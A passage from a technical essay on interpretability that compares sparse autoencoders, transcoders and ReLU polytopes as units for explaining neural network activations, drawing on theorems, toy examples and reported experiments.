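where mᵢ is the mean of the cell's data and the sum runs over its top Kᵢ principal components uⱼ. These are the perpendicular directions in which the data in that cell vary most. So the best method resembles k-means with a separate PCA in every cell. If each component carries a fixed cost λ, as each active latent does under an L0 penalty, the best choice is to keep the components along which the data's variance is greater than λ. A cell whose data lie near a line gets one component, and a cell with more spread gets more.

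If we keep the cells of any trained SAE and replace the map in each one with the best map of the same rank, the error on the training data can't increase, because the SAE's own map was already one of the candidates.

In exchange, the SAE's directions keep the same meaning in every cell. In the local PCA method, each cell has its own components, and the first component in one cell is unrelated to the first in another. A researcher would have to start labelling again in each cell, which is the reason clusters of polytopes failed. In an SAE, latent i contributes (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)dᵢ in every cell where it is on. In the table above, latent 1 adds (x₁, 0) whenever it is on, whichever other latents are active.

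Sharing directions also makes the fitting possible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses default settings of K = 64, four times as many latents as dimensions, and five million training activations. With 768-dimensional activations, this gives 3,072 latents and more than 10^133 sets of 64. Almost none of the corresponding cells could contain a training activation, so there would be no data for computing their principal components. The SAE still has a map for each of these cells, built from the 3,072 directions it learned from activations in other cells. The map may not work well in a cell that had no training activations, and the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues on new combinations were not encouraging.

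### One hundred points

Budd and colleagues illustrated the comparison with 100 points in a plane. Forty percent lay along a noisy horizontal line, 30 percent in a small square and 30 percent along a noisy diagonal. They trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents and K set to 1 or 3, and compared them with k-means with three groups and with local PCA, which used the same groups with one principal component each. The SAEs' error was consistently lower than k-means' and higher than local PCA's.

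They took this as agreement with the theory, but the test is loose. The theorem compares different maps on equal terms, whereas here local PCA had three cells and the SAE with K = 1 had up to 80. An SAE with K = 3 could in principle reconstruct the points perfectly, because two latents that are always on can record any position in a plane, so its remaining error probably comes from training rather than its architecture. Two of the three clusters were also roughly straight lines, the shape that a single principal component fits best. The theorem holds regardless of the experiment.

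Budd and colleagues also based a training method on this geometry. Only the encoder affects the cells, and once it is fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary linear regression. The method therefore alternates between adjusting the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the decoder exactly. On MNIST digits it beat standard training, particularly when data were scarce. It also did better for ReLU SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, where it made the SAE's own activations about 15 percent sparser. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, it was unstable at small K and still worse than standard training at K = 320 and K = 640. The Gemma experiments used at most 10,000 activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used eight billion, so the gain may not matter at the usual scale.

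### Do the directions determine the cells?

Nelson and colleagues prove that the decoder directions do not always determine which latents should be on. Researchers therefore cannot always treat the dictionary as a full description. With some dictionaries, for any continuous encoder that makes some use of every direction, there is a second encoder that reconstructs the activations equally well but turns on different latents for some activations.

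Three directions are enough to produce this ambiguity. If a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) can be written as either twice the first direction plus the second, or the first plus the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so accuracy and sparsity give no reason to prefer either. Nelson and colleagues show that the problem largely goes away if directions that occur together are close enough to perpendicular, a condition researchers can check on a trained SAE.

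Even when there is one best set of latents, the encoder may not find it. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each carry out a single step of an iterative method for finding sparse coefficients. FISTA, the algorithm that outperformed SAEs on new combinations of concepts, repeats such steps many times. A one-step encoder is limited to the simple boundaries described above, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that such encoders aren't expressive enough to learn the usual solutions.

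### Which concepts can a latent pick out?

The choice of activation function can therefore affect which concepts an SAE finds, as well as how well it reconstructs activations. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Projecting Assumptions* by looking at a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is on. For a latent to respond to only one concept, its receptive field must contain the activations that have the concept and exclude all others.

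For ReLU and JumpReLU the region is a half-space, so one flat boundary has to separate the concept from everything else. Zhang and colleagues state the requirement exactly: the smallest convex region containing the concept's activations must not touch the smallest convex region containing the rest. (Several latents together can isolate concepts that no single latent can.)

For TopK, Hindupur and colleagues assume an encoder with no separate bias for each latent. Every boundary then passes through a common point, and the cells are unbounded pyramids with their tips at that point. Activations in the same direction from that point turn on the same latents, so the SAE can only tell concepts apart by angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

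The claim about angles depends on the SAE having no biases. Suppose the three-latent example had a fourth latent whose value was always 0.4. With K = 1, this latent would be active only in the triangle with corners (0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4). A TopK SAE with biases can therefore mark off a bounded region, though training may not produce one.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE with fewer of these restrictions, called SpaDE. It gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and computes

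f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − pᵢ‖²)

where pᵢ is latent i's prototype, λ controls the sparsity, and sparsemax replaces a list of numbers with the closest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. Most entries come out as exactly zero. A latent is on when its prototype is close to the activation compared with the others, and the number of active latents can vary. Despite the squared distances, SpaDE is also affine in each cell, because the ‖x‖² terms cancel as they do in a power diagram.

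### Tests on clusters and real activations

The first test used six equal clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternately 1 and 3 units away from it. A line can separate any far cluster from the rest, but not a near one, because the near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents and used F1 to score how well single latents matched a cluster. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster that the latent covers, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

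ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but no higher than about 0.5 on a near one. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both. All the SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, so reconstruction error could not be used to detect that some of them had missed a concept.

The half-space explains why ReLU could not score 1, but not the whole shortfall. A well-placed line could separate a near cluster and one far cluster from the other four. A latent with that boundary would be right half the time it fired and would cover the whole near cluster, for an F1 of about 0.67.

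TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster. The choice of K seems a more likely cause than TopK's geometry, which does not explain the result because the clusters all lie at different angles. Hindupur and colleagues used values of K from 4 to 64, but two numbers are enough to locate a point in a plane. They report that TopK had learned to use two latents as coordinates for all the data. This gives excellent reconstruction, but a researcher can learn nothing about the clusters from it.

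A second test instead varied the number of dimensions, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. With TopK, the error on a cluster fell below 20 percent of its variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and kept the error below 20 percent for nearly all of them. The best piecewise affine autoencoder also adapts in this way, but a fixed K prevents it.

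The results on neural networks supported the same conclusion. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, and its activations formed clusters by part of speech. SpaDE's best latents matched these clusters perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. The comparison favored the older autoencoders, which used the best settings found in a search, while SpaDE kept the settings chosen for the artificial clusters.

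The last test used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, on pictures from ten classes. SpaDE's latents again matched single classes best, with perfect scores for tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, French horns and gas pumps. However, these SAEs had only 200 latents, fewer than the activations' 768 dimensions, so they were quite unlike the large dictionaries researchers use on language models.

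All four tests used concepts that exclude one another, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Each word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each picture in the dataset has one class label. Regions work best for such concepts, because every activation belongs to exactly one region. SpaDE also suits them, since a latent with a prototype is close to a k-means cluster with a soft edge. It might do worse on the duck on a sunny day, where two concepts are fully present at once, because its coefficients must add up to 1 and one concept can get a larger share only if another gets less. The tests are good evidence that an encoder's geometry affects what it finds, but they don't show that SpaDE would be a better choice for language models.

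### Where the disagreement lies

Because SAEs have cells too, we can't prefer them on the ground that they have no regions, or fewer of them. We also can't reject regions on the ground that they never combine, since the maps in different encoder cells are sums of the same latents, just as the maps in the polytopes of a ReLU layer are sums of the same neurons. Clusters of polytopes were hard to combine because clustering discarded these shared parts and gave each group its own label, much as local PCA gives each cell its own components. The disagreement is over which parts to use when describing the regions, and an SAE uses a learned set of directions and thresholds.

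But two partitions of the same kind can still have boundaries in different places. The two-neuron layer described at the start has boundaries at x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. The ReLU SAE with three latents has the first boundary but not the second. The points (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) are in the same encoder cell, with all three latents on, but the layer's second neuron is on at one and off at the other. Training would not necessarily correct this, because an SAE's loss depends on how well it reconstructs the activation and how many latents it uses, and does not directly reward placing a boundary where the next layer has one.

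## Does a feature dictionary make the network's own polytopes unnecessary?

Suppose an SAE has correctly found two features, a and b, whose directions are at right angles. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), so its boundary is the line a + b = 1.5.

| Activation (a, b) | Active latents | a + b − 1.5 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | a and b | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
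| (1, 0) | a | −0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | a | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two activations share an encoder cell but lie in different polytopes. The same is true of the last two, which also have the same direction. The activations (1, 1) and (2, 0) are in different cells, but the neuron gives them the same output.

A list of active latents doesn't determine which neurons in the next layer are on. But an SAE also supplies the latents' values, and together with a neuron's weights, those values determine whether it is on. The SAE doesn't include the weights, because they belong to the next layer.

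The values also have to be accurate. In the pentagon network, a bias cut a true reading of 1 to 0.69. The same shrinkage at (1, 1) would give a + b = 1.38, and a researcher would wrongly predict that the neuron is off. If the reconstruction is wrong by a vector e, the neuron's weighted sum is wrong by w·e, and the predicted state is certain to be right if |w·e| < |w·x + b|. Small reconstruction errors flip only neurons near their boundaries, where the output is close to zero, so one such mistake matters little. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and the mistakes can add up.

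### Would a perfect dictionary predict which neurons fire?

Black and colleagues argued that even a perfect dictionary would leave a gap. If the active features have strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, a neuron with weights w and bias b is on when

Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + b > 0

Under superposition, few of the products w·dᵢ are exactly zero. Black and colleagues therefore thought that for most combinations of features, nobody could tell which neurons would be above threshold without calculating the interference. They wanted explanations that let a person model the network's behaviour mentally.

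It is difficult to work out a neuron's state by adding up each active feature's contribution to its input, but polytopes don't remove that difficulty. To find out which polytope an activation is in, a researcher has to calculate the same kind of sum for every neuron. With 50 active features and 10,000 neurons, the sums have 500,000 terms in total. It would help much more to know that most of these terms can be ignored. If a handful of features supplied nearly all of each neuron's input, a person could often predict its state from those features' labels and approximate strengths.

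### Reading directions between the nonlinearities

Nanda objected that the direction view never treated networks as linear. A linear layer can only transform and mix the directions it receives, so new meaningful directions must come from the nonlinearities. On his account, researchers interpret the directions before and after a nonlinearity, then explain how it turns the first set into the second. He granted that every ReLU network acts on polytopes, but noted that this includes networks with random weights. Supporters would therefore have to show that polytopes make a trained network easier to understand.

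His concrete case was a small transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers m and n and keeping the remainder after division by p. According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the network first represents each number by sines and cosines, such as cos(wm) and sin(wm), at several frequencies w. Its attention and MLP layers then combine them using identities such as

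cos(w(m + n)) = cos(wm)cos(wn) − sin(wm)sin(wn)

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(m + n − c)) and adds the results across frequencies w. The sum is largest at the right answer, where every cosine equals 1, because the cosines partly cancel at other answers. This explanation uses directions and does not require polytopes.

However, the original analysis of modular addition leaves out the step where polytopes would matter. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this analysis treated the ReLU layer as a black box and did not explain how the MLP produces the required values. The paper describes the MLP as computing a numerical integral.

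An idealised layer shows how that could work. Give each neuron a phase φ, and let it compute

ReLU(cos(wm − φ) + cos(wn − φ))

If we then multiply each output by cos(2φ) and add up the results over many evenly spaced phases, the total is very nearly proportional to cos(w(m + n)), apart from a factor that depends only on m − n. Without the ReLU, the total would be zero. So the result depends on the on/off states, but nobody has to list the polytopes, because one rule covers them all. For any input, the neurons that are on are those whose phases fall in a particular half of the circle. This supports Nanda's choice of directions as the parts, but it also shows that the account is incomplete without an explanation of the thresholds.

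### Does normalization favour directions?

Nanda also raised an objection specific to transformers, whose normalization layers, such as LayerNorm, rescale an activation to roughly a fixed length each time an attention or MLP layer takes it as input. Rescaling doesn't change which feature a direction represents, but it can move an activation into a different polytope. The scaling factor would be hard for the model to control because it depends on everything the model is representing at that point. Nanda suspected that training therefore favors meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

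In the two-feature example, both mismatches in the table disappear if normalization rescales every activation to length √2 before the neuron receives it. The activations (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1) then both become (1, 1), which turns the neuron on, while (1, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1.41, 0), which leaves it off.

But normalization makes the neuron depend on other features too. If we add a third feature, c, at right angles to the others and with strength 2, the activation (1, 1, 2) shrinks to about (0.58, 0.58, 1.15). Then a + b falls to 1.15 and the neuron switches off, even though it has no weight on c.

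Black and colleagues agreed that normalization might favour directions, but said they hadn't thought about it much. They replied that each layer is still nonlinear and that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, every polytope is unbounded and is "essentially" a direction.

When a neuron's boundary passes through the origin, the direction of the whole activation determines whether the neuron is on, but a single feature's direction does not. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the strengths of two features, is on at every positive multiple of (1, 0) and off at every positive multiple of (1, 2). Scaling an activation by a positive number therefore doesn't switch this neuron on or off, but adding feature b can still switch it off.

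Length can also matter in later layers, because a transformer adds each layer's output to the layer's unnormalized input. If the input doubles, normalization cancels the doubling and the layer's output stays the same, so the sum usually points in a new direction. Nanda also mentioned that some GPT-2 models seem to have one very large direction in the residual stream, which might preserve information about length. If that direction accounts for most of the total length, normalization scales every input by nearly the same factor, so differences in the other features' sizes between inputs remain.

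So normalization weakens the argument that Black and colleagues drew from scaling image activations. It does not show that researchers can ignore the thresholds.

### Transcoders replace the partition

An SAE describes the input to an MLP layer and leaves the layer itself unexplained. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that encodes the layer's input x in the same way as an SAE, but uses the coefficients f to imitate the layer's output:

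MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, uses transcoders instead of SAEs because it is hard to trace one SAE feature's effect through an MLP. An SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem because its latents are computed from the MLP's input and used to predict its output. The direct effect of an earlier latent i on a later latent j, before j's threshold is applied, is fᵢ(dᵢ·wⱼ), where fᵢ is the activation of i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and wⱼ is the encoder row of j. Only fᵢ depends on the input. Dunefsky trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

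A transcoder replaces the layer's polytopes with its own encoder cells, so it still has regions. In the two-feature example, it could learn a latent that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), and its cells would then match the layer's polytopes. In a real layer, thousands of neurons may be on while only about a hundred latents are active. As in an SAE, the rank of the map in each cell is at most the number of active latents, so the transcoder usually can't apply the same map as the layer.

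Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method across layers. A latent in their cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) f^(ℓ′), summed over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because one latent can stand for a feature that several layers amplify in turn. In graphs of how latents affect one another, they reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. They have been trained with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

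### How faithful are the replacements?

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50 percent.

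Replacement does less damage to image models in some tests. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that an image generator with all 32 of its MLPs replaced produced qualitatively the same pictures, though not identical. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but did worse when transcoders replaced every layer at every position.

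To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors, then add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of this correction. They therefore changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The effects differed considerably more after further layers, particularly in size, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because the normalization factors are frozen.

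*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can give the right output and still respond wrongly to a change in the input. The target network computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. When the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, ..., 0) appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that vector, although the target network has no such unit. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active latent replaces three.

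Suppose such a latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its value to the first three outputs. On the repeated vector it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, it gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, while the target network gives 0.5, 1, 1. Measuring error only on the repeated vector would not reveal this difference.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second computes the AND. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs by using eight first-layer latents as a lookup table, without activating any second-layer latents. Letting an already active latent contribute to a later layer adds little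 to the sparsity penalty, while activating another latent adds more. A commenter suggested testing inputs other than the 16 true/false combinations, since a wrong mechanism matters most when it leads to wrong predictions.

Comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's provides a sharper test. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes to the input change the output. In a ReLU layer, it is the matrix of the affine map in the current polytope, so the comparison checks whether the transcoder's learned cell and the network's own polytope apply similar maps.

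Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison for several language models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Even after the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian can therefore account for only about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the layer's, measured by squared size. Nearly all the agreement came from latents whose encoder and decoder closely matched a single neuron. These latents alone had about the same cosine similarity to the layer's Jacobian as the whole transcoder, while the others had only about 0.05.

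This is awkward for the claim that dictionaries make the network's own partition unnecessary, because the latents that best matched the layer's behaviour were the ones that had recovered its neurons. Even these fired only about a third as often as their neurons, so their thresholds did not coincide. (The models use gated neurons, which have no exact polytopes, but the Jacobian comparison still applies.)

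Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for a layer from its own most active neurons plus one learned linear map. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the model's predictions less. That comparison favored the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly on the measure they used to score it. Transcoders were better at representing specific two-word phrases, with latents that fired on the right phrase for 75.6 percent of the phrases tested, while neurons did so for almost none. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such units.

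A low Jacobian score does not prove that all the remaining latents are wrong. Olah argues that a perfect match would be undesirable under superposition. If a feature uses ten neurons that also serve other features, their Jacobian contains small terms for those other features, which an explanation should leave out. The Jacobian also covers only very small changes. But superposition doesn't explain why the agreement was so concentrated in latents that copy neurons.

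Using more latents may not help. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that the match between Jacobians seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They had better results with units that each apply a whole matrix when the input meets a condition, so the number of active units doesn't limit the map's rank. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) uses a related design and also reports better accuracy than transcoders at the same sparsity. Both designs partly return to the polytope idea, in which each region has its own linear map.

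### Interference in a tiny language model

Even a perfect set of features would have to share a limited number of dimensions, and the resulting interference may or may not be small enough to ignore. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured it at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The MLP has 1,024 ReLU neurons, and the model has no biases or normalization, so every neuron's boundary passes through the origin. Scaling the MLP's input up or down therefore cannot switch a neuron on or off, but changing the combination of features can.

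They described the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated the direct weight between every pair of connected units, including input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens. This produced about 331 million "virtual weights". Every connection passes through a 256-dimensional space, so the model cannot set all the weights independently. Weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

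For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but other contributions outweigh it. A researcher who read only the largest weights would misunderstand what the model does after "IN".

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, which has probability pⱼ, this is approximately

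½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where E is an average over text. A large weight scores low if its target is never plausible when its source is active, as with "utions". A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove it.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights, about 232 million of them, raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38. That lowers the typical probability of the correct token by roughly 1 percent. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

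These results are evidence against the strong version of the argument from combinations. The researchers removed hundreds of millions of individually negligible contributions together, and the predictions barely changed, even though that many contributions could have added up to something important. The scores for weights leading into latents also included cases where removing the weight would switch a latent on or off.

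But the study did not produce a short explanation. In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4 percent of all virtual weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99 percent would require 13.6 percent. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units for a sparse description. Their model also kept a correction for the transcoder's reconstruction error, so the small rise in loss does not measure how faithful the transcoder was.

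### When can researchers ignore the polytopes?

Whether a feature dictionary makes the polytopes unnecessary depends on what the dictionary is for. To find out what information a layer contains, researchers mainly need accurate latents, and the next layer's boundaries hardly matter. Olah similarly argues that a dictionary of representations can be inconvenient for explaining computation without being misleading, whereas a transcoder can be misleading because it is meant to show how the layer works.

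To predict what the network will do next, researchers need interference to be too weak to switch important neurons on or off. They also need a replacement layer that responds to changes as the original does. The tiny model provides some evidence that interference is weak, at least on ordinary text, but current transcoders are much less convincing as replacements.

Inputs also have to stay close to the training distribution, because a contribution that is harmless on ordinary text may determine the output on a strange prompt. The pruning test could not detect this because it used held-out text from the same collection as the training data. Ameisen and colleagues used a dictionary to try to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. On the scrambled words, almost everything in the graph was reconstruction error, and they could not find where the refusal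 came from. For a ReLU layer, the polytope containing such a prompt would give the exact map, but as a large matrix of unlabelled numbers.

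## Do groups of latents or local regions make better units?

A single latent captures very little of an activation, while a full activation pattern is so specific that it almost never recurs. Two proposals from 2026 use intermediate units. One uses groups of SAE latents that are active together, and the other uses soft regions of activation space, each with a few directions of its own. Researchers have become interested in regions again partly because some features do not seem to fit on a single direction.

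### What a list of directions leaves out

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a hypothetical SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly and has an accurate label for every latent. Suppose someone has only the labels and a record of which latents are active on each input. They could build a copy of the activation space by giving each latent an arbitrary direction nearly perpendicular to the others. If features overlap only because the network has fewer dimensions than features, the copy should be as useful as the original.

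A list of feature labels is incomplete because the positions of features carry information too. In language models, the directions for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do those for the months. Superposition gives no reason for this order, though it would be unremarkable for the seven days to have similar directions. The order is useful because, if the days are evenly spaced, rotating the plane by about 51 degrees moves every day to the next one, so a single matrix can compute "tomorrow". The days could go around the circle in 720 different orders, and only six of them let a single rotation do this, but the list of labels would be the same for all 720.

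An SAE's decoder matrix records the direction of every latent, but Apollo Research argues that giving someone a huge matrix explains no more than giving them the network's weights.

Overlap between directions need not cause errors, either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between latents i and j as

(dᵢ·dⱼ) E[fᵢfⱼ]

where dᵢ and dⱼ are their decoder directions, fᵢ and fⱼ their activations, and E an average over inputs. Neighbouring days on the circle have a dot product of about 0.62, but if no word activates both latents, the average is zero and so is the interference. A network can therefore use overlap to record how features are related, at little cost.

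*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways an SAE can represent a curved feature, such as a circle. A compact group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, or many latents can tile the curve, with different ones active in different places. For the days of the week, three directions 120 degrees apart would be a compact group, since they can reproduce any point in the plane without negative coefficients. Tiling might use one latent per day. Both can reconstruct the activations well, but seven separately labeled latents don't show that the days form a circle.

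In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) arrives at a mixture of regions and directions from theory. The paper models possible inputs as randomly occupied points on a lattice, where each connected cluster represents inputs that require the same behaviour. A network then needs "context features" to identify the cluster and "component features" to give coordinates within it. The coordinates of a cluster are all in use together and are sparse only because most inputs belong to other clusters, as with the 50 variables of the animal-drawing network. The lattice is highly idealised, and the model agrees only qualitatively with findings on real networks.

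### When is a group of latents selective?

Because researchers label latents in practice by reading examples that activate them, Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs. They count a latent as having learned the concept if it is active on the same set. A single latent is often too broad to match one concept, because with ReLU its region is half of activation space, which can contain several unrelated concepts. An encoder cell is usually too narrow, because it fixes which latents are active.

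Their unit fixes only a chosen group M of latents:

θ_M = the set of inputs on which every latent in M is active

The other latents may be on or off, so one unit normally covers many encoder cells. Such a unit is much like the partial patterns a commenter suggested for polytopes, except that it can require latents to be on but not off.

A ReLU unit is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, and this determines which concepts it can separate from the rest. Let C be the activations that have the concept and D all the others, and let Conv(S) be the smallest convex set containing a set S. As noted earlier, one latent can separate C from D only if Conv(C) and Conv(D) do not overlap. Ignoring points exactly on a boundary, some finite group of latents can separate them if and only if Conv(C) contains no points of D, which is a weaker condition.

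Four small clusters in a plane show the difference. Suppose they lie at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). A latent with the value x₁ − 1 is active only on the cluster at (2, 0). No single latent can isolate the cluster at the origin, because the other three form a triangle around it. Three latents can do it together:

| Cluster | z₁ = 1 − x₁ | z₂ = 1 − x₂ | z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
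| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 1 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| (−2, −2) | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 and 2 |

Each latent is active on three of the four clusters, so anyone labelling it alone would call it polysemantic. The latents in the group are all active together only on the central cluster. But if the three outer clusters are examples of one concept, no group of ReLU latents can isolate that concept, however large the dictionary, because any convex region that covers all three clusters also covers the origin.

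These conditions are easy to meet for the days of the week. A single latent can separate any one day from the others on the circle, and a group can isolate any set of days. However, an on/off unit records only which days are in the set, so it again loses their order around the circle. Groups of latents help with awkwardly shaped concepts, but they don't explain the geometry that Apollo Research described.

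Groups also make many more names available. If each concept has its own group of at most k latents from a dictionary of d, the number of concepts is at most

C(d,1) + C(d,2) + … + C(d,k)

where C(d,i) again counts the ways to choose i latents from d. With one latent per concept, a million concepts need a million latents. With groups of up to two, the bound allows as few as 1,414 latents, and with groups of up to three, 182. This is only a ceiling. Many groups will never be active together, some will have the same region, and a TopK SAE can't use groups larger than K.

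Fitting one concept closely can also take many latents. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex region in r dimensions, the error can fall at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)) with a well-chosen group of m latents. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents in two dimensions and 32 times as many in 11.

### Groups in trained autoencoders

The theorems show which units could exist, but training may produce different latents. To test trained SAEs, Zhang and colleagues ranked latents by how well each one alone matched a concept, then measured the F1 of the region where the best N were all active. For a surrounded cluster in a plane, the best ReLU latent scored 0.405 and a group of seven scored 0.887. With TopK, the score rose from 0.441 for one latent to 0.958 for three. These figures come from the best of ten training runs.

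They repeated the test on two real datasets. One was Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes, which they converted to activations with the image model DINOv3. The other was sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with the review's star rating and converted with an OpenAI text embedding model. Using five ReLU latents raised the F1 for the tench class from 0.446 to 0.768, and using three raised the F1 for one-star sentences from 0.541 to 0.590.

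Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate with one flat boundary, and a linear classifier made almost no errors on it. The group of latents helped because the SAE had no single latent with that boundary, so the improvement does not show that the concept needs several boundaries. The Yelp scores may be low partly because every sentence takes the rating of its whole review, so a neutral remark about parking can count as a one-star sentence.

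Among ReLU SAEs, a group of latents scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts in the two datasets. But when TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of the 15. A TopK latent's region has extra boundaries because the latent competes with others. The TopK results weaken the practical case for groups, since changing the activation function often worked better than combining latents.

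Even the best groups captured less of the class information in the activations than linear classifiers did. On Imagenette, the classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.998 on their training data, compared with 0.897 for the best TopK units and 0.752 for the best ReLU units. The gap is large, although the comparison favours the classifiers because they learned directly from the labels.

Groups did better on a concept that was missing from training. When the SAEs were trained only on the other nine classes, a group of TopK latents still identified tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when training included tench. For ReLU, the corresponding scores were 0.74 and 0.87, and the group found 61 percent of the tench pictures. This is some evidence that latents can combine to describe something new, although the experimenters needed labelled pictures of tench to choose the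 group.

Groups of latents would be more useful if researchers could predict what a group means from the labels of its members. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, choosing pairs that fired together at least five times as often as chance. A language model could write an accurate rule for the shared tokens of only 37 pairs. In 14 of these, the shared tokens matched the evident common meaning of the two latents. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for words meaning "outdated" overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". In another 16, the shared tokens captured only part of what the latents had in common. In the remaining seven, the shared tokens had a clear meaning that neither latent suggested. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of sorting or arranging overlapped on verbs meaning add,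 insert or delete.

Zhang and colleagues count such new meanings as a strength, because a dictionary can then express concepts that no single latent represents. But these meanings are a problem for anyone who wants compositional parts. If a group's meaning does not follow from its members, each group needs its own label, and the huge number of possible groups is no longer an advantage.

### Feature absorption

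Treating concepts as sets also makes two common faults in SAEs easy to describe. In feature splitting, the region of one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes roughly the union of several narrower, mostly separate regions in a larger one. In feature absorption, a broad latent stays off on some inputs that have its concept because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" may not fire on "stasis".

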